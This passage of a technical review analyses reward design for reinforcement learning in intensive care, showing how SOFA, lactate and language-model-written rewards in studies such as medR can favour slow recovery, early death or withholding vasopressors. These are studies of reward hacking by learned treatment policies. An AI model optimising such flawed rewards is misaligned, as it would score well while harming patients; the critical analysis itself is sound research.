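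A head start can still matter when the program learns from records alone. As the previous section showed, a treatment that no doctor tried in some state keeps its starting value. With a potential of −0.125 times SOFA, such a treatment in a patient with a SOFA of 16 in effect starts at −2 instead of 0, so it looks worse than it would without shaping. The theorem applies to the true best policy, which a program with gaps in its data may not find with or without shaping.

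Xu and colleagues use the potential-based form in medR, with potentials built from SOFA, lactate and other measurements. Raghu and colleagues did not use this form, so each term in their formula needs to be checked to see whether it changes the best treatment.

### The two SOFA terms

The term for a change in SOFA is almost potential-based. With Φ again at −0.125 times SOFA:

−0.125 × (new SOFA − old SOFA) = [γΦ(new) − Φ(old)] − 0.125 × (1 − γ) × new SOFA

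The part in square brackets is a proper shaping reward. The remainder is a penalty for the level of the score. With γ at 0.99 and a SOFA of 10, this penalty is 0.0125 points per step, or about 0.2 over 18 steps, which is far less than 15.

A low discount factor makes the leftover term large. At a discount factor of 0.7, it is 0.3 times the weight on SOFA. Rewarding a program only for falls in SOFA would then favour nearly the same policy as penalising it for the level of SOFA, at least in a long record, so the choice between the two designs matters less than it seems.

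The formula also lacks the refund at the end. Without it, the total reward is about 1 point lower for a patient who leaves the record with a SOFA of 15 than for one who leaves with 5, even after 18 steps of discounting. This difference is several times the level penalty and acts as a modest bonus for having a low score when the record happens to stop.

The penalty for an unchanged score is not potential-based. If γ is 1, potential-based shaping must give 0 for staying in the same state, but this term gives −0.025. If γ is below 1, Φ would have to be 0.025 ÷ (1 − γ) in every state with a score above 0 to produce the penalty. A move from 9 to 8 would then also give −0.025, but this term gives 0 for that move.

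As a result, the two SOFA terms together favour a fluctuating score over a steady one. If SOFA stays at 8 for two steps, the total reward falls by 0.05. If it rises to 9 and returns to 8, the two changes cancel and the total reward falls by almost nothing. The difference can reach at most 0.45 over a full record of 18 steps, so the flaw is more theoretical than practical.

### Lactate: slow recovery earns more than fast recovery

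The lactate term is neither small nor potential-based. A quick test is to follow a patient round a loop. With γ at 1, potential-based rewards add up to 0 whenever a patient returns to the starting state, because the first and last potentials are the same. Suppose lactate jumps from 2 to 6 mmol/L in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four:

- The rise costs 2 × tanh(4), or 2.0 points.
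- The four falls earn 4 × 2 × tanh(1), or 6.1 points.

Lactate is back where it started, but the program has gained 4.1 points, or 3.9 with γ at 0.99. This happens because tanh caps the penalty, so a jump of 4 loses barely more points than a jump of 2, while each fall is small enough to keep most of its reward. Without tanh, the penalty for the rise and the reward for the falls would both be 8 points and would cancel out.

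This result comes from the formula, not from observing a trained policy. A policy could exploit the loop only if some treatments made lactate jump and then let it fall gradually, and the treatments in the records may not do that.

The same flaw has a less exotic consequence. Consider four patients whose lactate falls from 6 to 2:

| How lactate falls from 6 to 2 mmol/L | Time with four-hour steps | Reward before discounting |
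|---|---|---|
| 1 fall of 4 | 4 hours | 2.0 |
| 2 falls of 2 | 8 hours | 3.9 |
| 4 falls of 1 | 16 hours | 6.1 |
| 8 falls of 0.5 | 32 hours | 7.4 |

The slowest recovery earns more than three times as much as the fastest. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the 7.4 only to 7.1. This can affect the choice between ordinary treatments. If one clears lactate within four hours and another takes more than a day, the slower one earns more reward, all else being equal.

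The reward also depends on how often doctors order the test. Researchers commonly fill gaps between laboratory results by carrying the last value forward. If a patient's lactate falls by 1 in each of four steps and doctors measure it every time, the rewards total 6.1 points. If doctors measure the same patient's lactate only before the first step and after the last, the whole fall appears in one step and the total is 2.0 points for the same recovery.

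A simple way to avoid these effects is to apply the cap to lactate itself instead of to the change. A potential of −2 × tanh(lactate ÷ 4), with the end state at 0, also keeps every step within 2 points, but its rewards telescope, so neither the speed of the fall nor a detour through a high value changes the total.

### SOFA counts the treatment

Part of the SOFA score measures the treatment doctors are giving, a different problem that no choice of weights removes. *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* lists norepinephrine, epinephrine, dopamine and dobutamine as the drugs that count towards the circulation score.

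Suppose a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 72 mmHg on 0.08 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, for a cardiovascular SOFA score of 3. The doctors stop the drug, and the pressure drops to 62 mmHg and the score to 1. SOFA has improved by two points although blood pressure has got worse. Raghu and colleagues' formula gives a reward of 0.25 for this change, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues' gives 2. If the reward is minus SOFA, it is 2 points higher at every step while the drug stays off than it was on the drug.

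Doctors ordinarily give vasopressors to patients who need them, so the dose is a fair sign of how sick the circulation is. That is no longer true when a program chooses the dose. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the SOFA score in its simulator depends on the treatment as well as on the patient. It also subtracts a separate penalty for vasopressors, so each dose counts against the policy twice. There may be good reasons to discourage high doses, but a designer should choose that penalty deliberately, taking into account the one already in SOFA.

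Which drugs count depends on the version of the score. *External validation of a modified cardiovascular sequential organ failure assessment score* points out that vasopressin, now in common use, is not represented in the original SOFA. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* changes this. The revised score adds the doses of norepinephrine and epinephrine together, with thresholds at 0.2 and 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and any other vasopressor, or any drug that strengthens the heartbeat, scores points at any dose. A drug counts only if the patient gets it by continuous infusion for at least an hour. With a mean arterial pressure of at least 70, the circulation scores are:

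| Treatment (norepinephrine in micrograms per kg per minute) | Original SOFA | SOFA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0 | 0 |
| Norepinephrine 0.08 | 3 | 2 |
| Norepinephrine 0.12 | 4 | 2 |
| Norepinephrine 0.25 | 4 | 3 |
| Vasopressin alone | 0 | 2 |
| Norepinephrine 0.08 and vasopressin | 3 | 3 |
| Norepinephrine 0.25 and vasopressin | 4 | 4 |

Doctors often add vasopressin so that they can reduce norepinephrine. If this lowers a patient's norepinephrine dose from 0.12 to 0.08, the original SOFA score improves from 4 to 3, but SOFA-2 worsens from 2 to 3. A program learning when to start vasopressin would therefore be rewarded for this decision under the original score and penalized for it under SOFA-2.

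The revision removes a loophole, since a program can no longer lower the score by switching to a drug that doesn't count. But it also makes more of the score depend on treatment. A patient on dialysis scores 4 for the kidneys, and a patient given a drug for delirium scores 1 for the brain even if fully alert. A patient with poor blood oxygen (a ratio of 140, for example) scores 3 on a ventilator and normally at most 2 without one. These rules make sense for describing how sick patients are, but they would be hazardous in the reward of a program that controlled ventilators or dialysis.

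SOFA-2 also takes the worst reading for each organ over 24 hours, so an improvement doesn't show in the score until the last bad reading is a day old. If researchers recalculate the score every four hours, the reward can go to a treatment given six steps after the one that helped.

A strictly potential-based SOFA reward would avoid these problems in one respect, because any effect of a dose on the score would cancel out of the total reward by the end of the stay. The problems come from penalties on the score's level, records that end without the final term that cancels earlier rewards, and low discount factors that put most of the weight on the next few readings.

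### Are the intermediate rewards too small to matter?

Raghu and colleagues deliberately kept the intermediate rewards small relative to the final one. If survival earns a reward of 15 and a typical step earns less than 2, flaws in the intermediate rewards may be harmless.

Their data give this reply some support. In the same cohort, Raghu, Komorowski and Singh found that the doctors' treatment had an average return of 9.90. Since 87% of these patients survived, the final rewards alone would average 11.1 without discounting. Assuming γ was 0.99 and stays lasted about 14 steps, they would average about 9.7, so the intermediate rewards would add only about 0.2 per patient and survival would account for nearly all of the average.

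But an average over patients is little help in comparing treatments. A program compares two doses by the difference in their returns, and most doses make only a small difference to survival. Survival scores 30 points more than death, so a treatment that saves two more patients in every hundred gains 0.6 points before discounting. Lowering lactate by an extra 0.3 mmol/L, and keeping it there until the record ends, also gains about 0.6, so the formula treats the two as equally good.

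By the same conversion, the 4.1 points for the lactate loop are worth about 14 lives per hundred patients, as is the advantage of clearing lactate in 16 hours instead of four. A one-point fall in SOFA is worth 0.4 lives per hundred. For comparison, each extra point on SOFA-2 is associated with about 38% higher odds of dying in the ICU, or about four more deaths per hundred in a group with 13% mortality. That is only a correlation, and lowering the score by a point might not save anyone. Still, the weights don't seem to reflect how well either measurement predicts death.

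The limit of ±20 on total reward in the language-model paper means that a survivor can gain at most 5 points from lactate and SOFA. Raghu and colleagues limited their Q-values to about the same range. But 5 points still equals the difference in expected reward between a treatment with 80% survival and one with 97%.

In the 2018 paper, Raghu, Komorowski and Singh trained a neural network to predict how patients respond to treatment, and used it to improve on a copy of the doctors' policy. Their best combination followed the new policy for patients with medium SOFA scores and the doctors' policy for everyone else. One off-policy estimate put its return at 12.1, against 10.2 for the doctors' policy alone. That gain of 1.9 could mean about six more survivors per hundred patients or, if lactate fell gradually, the same number of deaths and a lactate about 1 mmol/L lower at the end of the record.

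One remedy is to train with intermediate rewards and judge the policy without them. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, built on Raghu and colleagues' method but scored their policies with only +1 for a discharge and −1 for a death. This keeps lactate out of the reported result, but lactate still influences the policy. Shrinking an ordinary intermediate reward limits its effect on the policy but also weakens the feedback it was added to provide. Potential-based shaping avoids this trade-off. If the reward telescopes and the end state has a potential of 0, the reward can be any size without changing which policy is best.

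## Experiments that train policies on the same records with different hand-written rewards

Analysing a reward formula shows which treatments it could favour, but how closely a trained policy follows the formula also depends on the patients in the records and the treatments they received. Researchers can test how the reward affects the policy by training several policies on the same records and changing only the reward.

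### Adding a blood-pressure target to survival

In *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri (2023) trained two policies on 20,496 ICU stays from MIMIC-III, recorded from 2001 to 2012. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and kept the usual four-hour steps and 25 treatments. One policy learned from survival alone, with +100 for a patient alive after 90 days and −100 for a death. The other learned from the same final reward plus a penalty at each step of one point for every mmHg that mean arterial pressure (MAP) was below 65. A single step at a MAP of 55 therefore subtracts 10 points. Since survival scores 200 points more than death, this lowers the average reward as much as a drop of five percentage points in the survival rate.

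The penalty changed the advice. For patients with a MAP below 65, the two policies chose these treatments:

| Treatment (vasopressor doses in micrograms per kg per minute) | Survival reward | Survival reward and MAP penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No fluid | 5.5% | 27.8% |
| Vasopressor, 0.08 to 0.20 | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Vasopressor, 0.20 to 0.45 | 12.6% | 23% |
| Vasopressor, above 0.45 | 8.6% | 13.7% |

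With the penalty, the policy skipped fluid five times as often and chose vasopressor doses above 0.20 in 37% of cases instead of 21%. The doctors gave these patients no vasopressor 67% of the time.

Drudi and colleagues also conclude that the MAP policy is better. Its WIS score had a 95% lower confidence bound of 88.64, against 86.01 for the survival policy. Each policy was scored with the reward it had learned from, and such scores normally can't be compared. This matters less here because the MAP penalties can only lower a score, so the MAP policy would score at least as high on survival alone.

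Neither policy's score is believable. Without discounting, a score of 86 means that 93% of patients survive. The doctors' score is at most about 56, which means 78% survive. Either policy would have to prevent about two-thirds of all deaths by changing only fluid and vasopressor doses. If the method exaggerates both scores that much, a gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence that one policy is better. Drudi and colleagues suggest that aggressive vasopressor doses may be desirable, but showing that would take randomised trials of blood-pressure targets.

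### Scoring a policy by its own reward

Tan and colleagues explain why comparisons of policies trained with different rewards usually fail. If researchers score each policy on its own reward, the scores are in different units. A high score may also mean only that the training worked. A policy trained to lower lactate will tend to score well on lactate whether or not patients benefit, a problem that Tan and colleagues call reward circularity.

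Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, tried to avoid the problem of differing units by converting every score into a death rate. They trained policies with seven rewards on 14,012 patients from MIMIC-III, in one-hour steps from admission to discharge. None of the rewards includes survival. Each is a weighted sum of changes in two, four or six measurements, with tanh limiting the effect of large changes. SOFA and a shorter version called quick SOFA come from the definition of sepsis, and MAP and lactate from the definition of septic shock. A tree-based model ranked the last two, blood oxygen pressure and prothrombin time (how long blood takes to clot), as the most important for mortality. Yu and Huang chose the measurements themselves but fitted the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the doctors' decisions.

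For the conversion, they used the relation between return and mortality in the records. The results were:

| Measurements in the reward | Estimated return | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA, quick SOFA | −0.028 | 14.5% |
| MAP, lactate | −0.180 | 17.2% |
| Oxygen pressure, clotting time | −0.025 | 14.7% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, MAP, lactate | 0.029 | 14.1% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, oxygen pressure, clotting time | 0.037 | 13.9% |
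| MAP, lactate, oxygen pressure, clotting time | 0.231 | 11.3% |
| All six | 0.155 | 12.2% |
| Doctors' treatment | −0.029 | 14.5% |

MAP and lactate alone gave the worst result, and the same two with oxygen pressure and clotting time gave the best. Their estimated mortality rates differ by almost six percentage points, but the way returns were converted to mortality makes that difference unreliable. All eight pairs of return and mortality lie close to one straight line, with mortality falling by about 1.4 percentage points for each 0.1 of return. This suggests that Yu and Huang used a single conversion for all seven rewards, although each reward has its own units. They also list only one return for the doctors, who would have a different return under each reward. If there was a single conversion, doubling every weight in the best reward wouldn't change which policy is best, but it would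 lower that policy's estimated mortality from 11.3% to about 8%.

A separate conversion for each reward would fix the units. But patients who were less ill had both better measurements and fewer deaths, so we still couldn't use the relation between the two in the records to estimate how many deaths a treatment would prevent by improving the measurements.

The policies' advice seems to have varied less than the estimates. According to Yu and Huang, all seven policies favoured medium doses of both fluid and vasopressor, while the doctors most often chose a high dose of both.

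Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested the scoring method by including policies that no one would want to use. They used MIMIC-III sepsis records and three rewards: ±100 for survival or death, Raghu and colleagues' SOFA-lactate formula, and a reward from NEWS2, a warning score calculated mainly from vital signs. The NEWS2 reward subtracts the score, scaled to between 0 and 1, at every step, and subtracts another point for a death. They compared ten policies on nine measures in 13 groups of patients, for 17,550 evaluations in all.

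Under the NEWS2 reward, the doctors' treatment had an average return of −4.39. A policy that picked doses at random scored better, with a WIS score of −3.84, and the best trained policy scored barely better than that, at −3.79. Part of the problem is that the reward subtracts only 1 point for a death, so in a group with 15% mortality, preventing every death would raise the average return by just 0.15 points. Most of the random policy's apparent gain of 0.55 must therefore come from lower NEWS2 scores or from errors in the estimate.

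Luo and colleagues trace some of these errors to the weights. The patients who get the most weight are those whose treatment doctors were least likely to choose, and the model of the doctors' behaviour is also least accurate for these patients.

The ranking of learning methods also changed with the reward. Ordinary deep Q-learning won the most comparisons under the NEWS2 reward. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the Q-values of treatments that are rare in the records, won the most under the survival reward. Under the SOFA-lactate reward, a program that imitated the doctors won more often than any reinforcement learning method. Results from testing a new method with only one reward may therefore not hold under other rewards.

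### Using SOFA and lactate only to rule treatments out

One way to avoid circularity is to score every policy on survival, whatever reward it was trained on. Riachi and colleagues point out that such a sparse reward makes off-policy estimates more variable. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (Shirali, Schubert and Alaa, 2023) scores policies on survival despite this. In training, it uses the intermediate rewards only to discard treatments, then chooses among the rest using the survival reward.

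They used 20,912 stays from MIMIC-III, 4,917 of which ended in death within 90 days. The procedure, which they call pruning, has two phases and works like this:

1. Each step gets five separate rewards. One is the survival reward of ±100. The others are the fall in SOFA over one step and over two steps, and the fall in lactate over one step and over two.
2. A neural network learns five Q-values for every treatment in every state, one for each reward.
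3. For a given state, the program draws five random weights that add up to 1. It uses them to combine the five Q-values of each treatment into one total, then picks a treatment at random, with higher totals more likely.
4. It repeats the draw at least 75 times, three times the number of treatments, and discards any treatment that it never picked.
5. A second network learns from the survival reward alone and can choose only among the remaining treatments.

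Because the weights are random, researchers don't have to decide how many points of SOFA a fall in lactate is worth. The method usually keeps a treatment that looks good for SOFA but poor for lactate, because some of the draws put most of the weight on SOFA. It drops treatments that look poor under nearly all weights. Raising a setting called β makes the method stricter, because the program then picks the treatment with the highest total more consistently.

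Shirali and colleagues scored all the policies by WIS on the survival reward. The doctors' own treatment scored 51.9. The ranges in the table are standard errors over ten training runs.

| Pruning | WIS score | Treatments left, out of 25 | Doctors' actual choice still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 ± 18 | 25 | 100% |
| Light (β = 20) | 32 ± 12 | 19.7 | 94.7% |
| Moderate (β = 40) | 41 ± 15 | 11.6 | 83.3% |
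| Strict (β = 160) | 66 ± 19 | 4.1 | 49.4% |

The scores rise steadily with pruning, but only the strictest version scores higher than the doctors, and by less than one standard error. Part of the rise may come from the scoring method. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that WIS tends to favour policies that resemble the doctors' treatment, and strict pruning raised the share of decisions on which the policy and the doctors agreed from 10% to 22%. Pruning made no difference on a second measure, how well the Q-values separated patients who lived from those who died.

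The survival reward also has less influence than the design suggests. Strict pruning removes 21 of the 25 treatments, largely based on SOFA and lactate, before the second network starts. It may remove a life-saving treatment that makes these measurements worse for the next eight hours. Starting norepinephrine is an obvious candidate, because the drug itself adds points to SOFA.

Shirali and colleagues' program removed mostly extreme doses and combinations of little fluid with a lot of vasopressor, whereas Drudi and colleagues' MAP penalty had moved their policy towards less fluid and higher vasopressor doses. The results probably differ because a higher vasopressor dose tends to worsen SOFA while raising MAP. Two reasonable-looking measurements, applied to nearly the same patients, can therefore favour opposite treatments, and neither study can show which is right.

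The results of the two studies also depend heavily on the rest of the set-up. Both studies trained a policy on the same ±100 reward for 90-day survival, with about 750 states and 25 treatments. Drudi and colleagues' policy had a lower bound of 86, while the policies that Shirali and colleagues trained without pruning averaged between 14 and 51, depending on the algorithm and its settings. The differences in learning algorithm and evaluation details evidently mattered far more than the choice between Drudi and colleagues' two rewards, whose results were only a few points apart.

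Shirali and colleagues tested their idea more directly in a simple sepsis simulator, where they could run the policies and see the results. When they added intermediate rewards to the survival reward in the ordinary way, the results depended heavily on the weight given to the intermediate rewards. Raising that weight from 0.1 to 1 cut the average return from 2 to −8, worse than with survival alone. Policies trained with pruning stayed stable across the same range of weights.

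### Changing the reward used for scoring

In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained policies under one weighting of intermediate and final rewards, then scored them under others, a method they call cross off-policy evaluation. They reasoned that no one knows the right weighting, so a policy that looks good under only one is not safe to use.

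The data came from 1,118 ICU admissions of Covid-19 patients on ventilators in the Netherlands, lasting 12.8 days on average. At each one-hour step, the program chose two ventilator settings. One is PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure), the pressure the machine maintains in the lungs at the end of a breath to keep them from collapsing. The other is the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. Too little of either leaves the blood short of oxygen. Too much PEEP can reduce the heart's output, and too much oxygen is toxic to the lungs.

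The intermediate reward depended mainly on changes in the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the inspired air, and on changes in dead space, which is the share of each breath that does not help remove carbon dioxide. The final reward combined death, length of stay in the ICU and where the patient went after hospital. Roggeveen and colleagues wanted to reward quality of life, but they had too little information from after discharge, so they used length of stay as a rough substitute.

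They used six relative weights for the two parts: 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. With many combinations of network size and training settings, this gave 69,120 trained models. They took two policies from each model, for a total of 138,240. One always chose the treatment with the highest Q-value, and the other could move only to settings close to the current ones. They scored the policies with MAGIC, an off-policy method that blends importance sampling with predictions from a model.

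In the first round, 17,182 policies, about one in eight, did well. Roggeveen and colleagues then scored each of these under the five weightings it had not learned from. Only 9,635 still did well. The other 44% failed even though the patients were the same and only the balance between two parts of the reward had changed. Most studies train and score with a single weighting, so they cannot detect such failures.

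Some arithmetic shows what passing the test means. Suppose the weight multiplies the intermediate part, and compare three invented policies with the doctors' treatment:

| Policy | Change in intermediate part | Change in final part | Score at weight 0.25 | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 | −0.25 | +2 | +23 |
| B | −1 | +3 | +2.75 | +2 | −5 |
| C | +5 | −1 | +0.25 | +4 | +39 |

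Policies A and B look equally good at a weight of 1, but each fails at one end of the range. The method can catch fragile policies like these. Policy C makes the final part, which includes deaths, worse, but it still passes at every weight because its intermediate gain outweighs that loss even at the lowest weight.

The score is linear in the weight, so a policy that beats the doctors at both 0.25 and 8 must also beat them at every weight in between, and the four middle weightings add little. With estimated returns this holds only approximately, because MAGIC's blend can change with the reward. Scoring the two parts separately would be a stricter test and would reveal policy C's weakness.

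All six weightings also use the same measurements, so a policy that improves the oxygen ratio gets credit under each of them even if a better ratio doesn't help patients. Roggeveen and colleagues say that the method works only if each part of the reward is desirable in its own right, and that the best target for the oxygen ratio is not well defined. Another weakness of the ratio as a reward is that the policy sets the oxygen fraction in its denominator.

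Changing the reward also does not protect against luck. In importance sampling, a patient's weight depends on the treatments and not on the reward, so if a few patients who happened to recover dominate a policy's score, they dominate it under all six weightings of the reward. The risk is serious when researchers test 138,240 policies on a few hundred admissions, because some policies will look good by chance.

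Roggeveen and colleagues found a bias in a policy that scored in the top tenth and had positive results under every weighting. The model gave unusually low values to one combination of settings, a PEEP of 10 to 14 with 80% to 100% oxygen, so the policy would rarely recommend it. They found this bias by inspecting the Q-values rather than from any score, and judged that it could rule the model out for clinical use.

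### Comparing agreement with patients' outcomes

Two studies from 2026 compare policies without estimating returns. They measure how closely each patient's actual treatment matched what a policy recommended, then check whether patients with a closer match did better. This puts policies with different rewards on the same scale.

Tan and colleagues trained policies on the same stays, with the same algorithm and settings, and three hand-written rewards: survival alone, SOFA and lactate with survival, and NEWS2 with survival. For each patient, they averaged the distance between the doses doctors gave and those the policy advised. They related this distance to death in hospital, adjusting for age, other illnesses and how sick the patient was at the start. The coefficient was about 0.50 for both the survival policy and the SOFA-lactate policy, so the odds of death were about 65% higher for each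 standard deviation increase in distance. By this measure, adding SOFA and lactate made no difference. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, however, the survival reward gave the lowest return for both sepsis and ventilation.

A strong link between disagreement and death doesn't prove that a policy's advice is good, because useless advice can produce the same link. A policy that always advised no fluid and no vasopressor would disagree most with the doctors over patients who got the highest doses, and those are often the patients who were getting worse. Adjusting for the patient's condition at the start removes only part of this effect, because many patients deteriorate later. Tan and colleagues also checked a random policy and found only weak or inconsistent links with outcomes. That check doesn't test for this problem, because a random policy is not consistently far from high doses.

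Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, found a much larger difference between rewards. Using 47,144 ICU stays, they trained two policies to set hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative. One reward penalised only the patient's reported pain. The other also penalised death in the ICU or within 30 days of discharge, with ten times the weight of the pain penalty. They divided the pain penalty at each step by the length of the stay, so an early death does not improve the total reward simply by ending the pain penalties.

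Patients whose treatment was closer to what either policy recommended reported less pain. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy was associated with higher mortality (a rank correlation of 0.119), while closer agreement with the joint policy was associated with lower mortality (−0.316). Agreement with the joint policy was also more strongly associated with less pain, so the added penalty produced no visible trade-off between the two goals.

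The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. As the number and severity of these illnesses rose, the pain-only policy moved towards more opioids and less of the sedative propofol than the doctors had given. The joint policy moved the other way. Romero-Hernández and Camara note that lower opioid doses fit clinical guidelines for fragile patients. This is good evidence that leaving death out of the reward changes the advice for the patients most at risk from the drugs.

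This result is weaker evidence that the joint policy would save lives. Training had already pushed that policy towards treatments that went with survival in the records, so finding the same pattern in other patients from the same database is partly expected. Doctors also give opioids to keep dying patients comfortable. A policy that advises low opioid doses for the sickest patients will disagree with the doctors in those cases, and the deaths will make the policy look better. Romero-Hernández and Camara describe the effects as modest and as associations, not causes.

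## Experiments with rewards learned from records, notes and language models

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly chose the reward's measurements and weights by hand. Some groups instead derive the reward from the deaths in the records, from doctors' decisions and notes, or from the medical knowledge in a language model.

### Predicted risk of death

Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, trained a program on 18,200 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. On the advice of clinicians they worked with, they fitted a model to part of the records to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. After every four-hour step, the program paid a cost equal to the log-odds of that risk:

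cost = ln( risk ÷ (1 − risk) )

The penalty is 1.4 at a risk of 80%, zero at 50%, and −2.2 at 10%, which is in effect a reward. The fitted model sets the weight of each measurement from the deaths in the data, so nobody has to choose the weights.

A reward based on log-odds rises by about 0.7 when a patient's risk of death falls from 2% to 1%, and by the same amount when it falls from 50% to 33%, although the first change saves one patient in a hundred and the second saves 17. Adding up the log-odds over a stay counts the same possible death several times, because each step's estimate already covers the rest of the stay. The sum therefore doesn't measure a patient's odds of dying over the period, although Parbhoo and colleagues write that it does. A low-risk patient earns a reward for every extra step in the unit, and death ends the penalties for a patient whose risk is above 50%. The program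 planned only five steps ahead, which limits both effects.

A more basic objection is that a predicted risk depends on how doctors treated the patients in the data. Suppose doctors give norepinephrine within minutes to nearly everyone whose mean arterial pressure (MAP) falls to 50 mmHg, and 80% of these patients survive. The model will learn that a MAP of 50 means a 20% risk of death. The reward then penalizes a policy that leaves the pressure at 50 for only a 20% risk, although an untreated patient would be in far more danger.

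The objection does not rule out every use of predicted risk. If the predictions are correct for usual care and the record contains everything relevant about the patient, a policy that always picks the treatment with the lowest expected risk at the next step can't do worse than the doctors. This is a standard reinforcement learning result called policy improvement. However, it applies to the probability of death after one changed decision, and gives no guarantee for a program that adds up log-odds over several steps. Xu and colleagues raise another objection, that such rewards make the policy depend on an opaque predictor.

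### Inferring the goal from doctors' decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the treatments that doctors chose and searches for a reward under which those treatments would have been the best. Yu and Huang used it to fit the weights in their seven rewards. If doctors regularly accept a higher lactate in exchange for a better blood pressure, for example, the fitted reward will put more weight on blood pressure.

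The method assumes that doctors choose nearly the best treatment. Tan and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails because doctors differ in expertise, hospitals in their protocols and patients from each other. If doctors habitually give too much fluid, the inferred reward will favor giving a lot of fluid. A stronger assumption also leaves the policy less room to improve on the doctors, which was the reason for training it.

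Even a perfect doctor's treatment choices would not fully reveal the doctor's goal. A reward of 0 for everything makes all treatments equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Adding a potential-based term to a reward doesn't change which treatments are best, so researchers can't tell from a record of the best treatments whether the term is there. They have to narrow the set of possible rewards in advance, as Yu and Huang did when they picked the measurements.

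### medR: a reward written by a language model

In medR, Xu and colleagues had a language model write the reward as code. They tested it on three tasks with one-hour steps: fluids and vasopressors for 7,501 patients with sepsis, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients, and dialysis intensity for 857 patients.

Xu and colleagues first give the language model summary statistics for every measurement, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and with treatment. The model then picks the seven most useful measurements. They repeat this several times, keep the measurements it picks at least 60% of the time, and check the list with clinicians. They instruct the model to exclude anything that directly reflects treatment, to prevent *reward hacking* (scoring well on a reward without achieving its purpose). For sepsis, the final list was SOFA, lactate, MAP, heart rate,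 urine output and base excess (a measure of acid in the blood). The list includes SOFA even though its circulation score depends on the dose of norepinephrine, which is a treatment.

The model then writes 20 candidate rewards, all of this form:

reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) − cost of the doses

The potential, Φ, is higher when the measurements are closer to healthy values and when they are more recent. It also shrinks with time, to discourage long stays. Xu and colleagues include no reward for survival or penalty for death, because they consider a single outcome too noisy to learn from. They use survival only to check the candidates.

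They print a sample reward for sepsis. It gives each measurement a health score between 0 and 1:

| Measurement | Full score of 1 | Example of a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA | 0 | 0.37 at 10 |
| Lactate | 1.6 mmol/L or less | 0.50 at 3.0 |
| MAP | 75 mmHg | 0.61 at 57 or 93 |
| Heart rate | 85 beats per minute | 0.61 at 66 or 104 |
| Base excess | −2 | 0.61 at −4.5 |
| Urine output | 40 mL or more | 0.94 at 0 |

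A clinician would immediately notice the mistake in the last row. A patient who produces no urine gets 94% of the full score because the code measures the shortfall against a range of −3,000 to 4,400 mL, which makes the difference between 40 mL and nothing tiny. The printed code also uses an undefined quantity, so the version that ran must have been slightly different. Such errors are much easier to find in readable code than in a neural network that predicts death.

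In the sample, a reading's weight falls to 37% after six hours. This is a sensible way to handle old data, but it also means a dose can receive a reward because a laboratory result happened to arrive in the next hour.

### Whether medR rewards early recovery

Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid rewards that favour keeping a patient stable without recovery. Their example is a reward of one point for each hour with a MAP between 70 and 80 mmHg. A patient who stays in that range for 100 hours earns 100 points, while one who recovers and leaves after 20 hours earns 20. They report that combined rewards had this problem, but that medR forces the program to stabilise patients early.

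Xu and colleagues' evidence for the problem is indirect. Combined rewards did well on a score for survival but badly on a score for efficient treatment, and they add that policies trained on these rewards did poorly for ventilation and dialysis. In dialysis, however, the combined reward's policy scored −35.6, close to the −34.7 of the better of two medR versions, and the confidence intervals were more than 30 points wide.

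The claim about early recovery can be checked on paper. Because the potentials in the middle of a stay cancel out, the return after T hours is:

return = γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) − discounted cost of the doses

Consider four invented patients who all start with a potential of 0.3. The sample reward halves the potential every 48 hours and uses a γ of 0.99. Leaving out the cost of the doses, their returns are:

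| Patient | Potential at the end, before the time reduction | End of record | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers by hour 12 and stays well | 0.9 | Hour 72 | −0.15 |
| Recovers by hour 60 | 0.9 | Hour 72 | −0.15 |
| Does not improve | 0.3 | Hour 72 | −0.25 |
| Dies at hour 12 | 0.3 | Hour 12 | −0.08 |

Recovering two days earlier brings no extra reward overall, because the first patient gets a large reward at hour 12 but then gradually loses it as the potential shrinks. Early recovery increases the overall reward only if the record also ends early, for example because the patient leaves the unit.

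An early death also ends the record, and in this example it has the best return of the four. A potential of 0.3 is plausible for a dying patient, because a third of the sample potential depends on how recent the readings are, whatever they show, and doctors measure dying patients often. Setting the potential to 0 at the end of the stay, the usual fix, would remove this effect. But medR has no other reward for good health, so all patients with the same start would then have the same return except for the penalty for doses, and the best policy would be never to treat anyone.

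The penalty for doses makes up the larger part of the sample reward. It reaches 0.5 an hour when both drugs are at their highest level and is 0.06 an hour for the lowest level of vasopressor alone. By hour 72, the difference between perfect health and the worst possible readings is worth only 0.17, less than the 0.19 penalty for three hours on the lowest vasopressor dose. A program that followed this reward strictly would therefore withhold vasopressors from almost everyone. Xu and colleagues' training method partly prevents this, because it avoids treatments that doctors rarely gave to similar patients.

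### How medR chooses and compares rewards

No one can try out the 20 candidates on patients, so Xu and colleagues rank them by three scores calculated from the records:

- The *survival* score is the correlation between a patient's total reward and an outcome measure. That measure is 1 for survival plus the share of the stay in which SOFA was less than two points from its level on admission.
- The *confidence* score is higher when stays with recent readings have higher total rewards.
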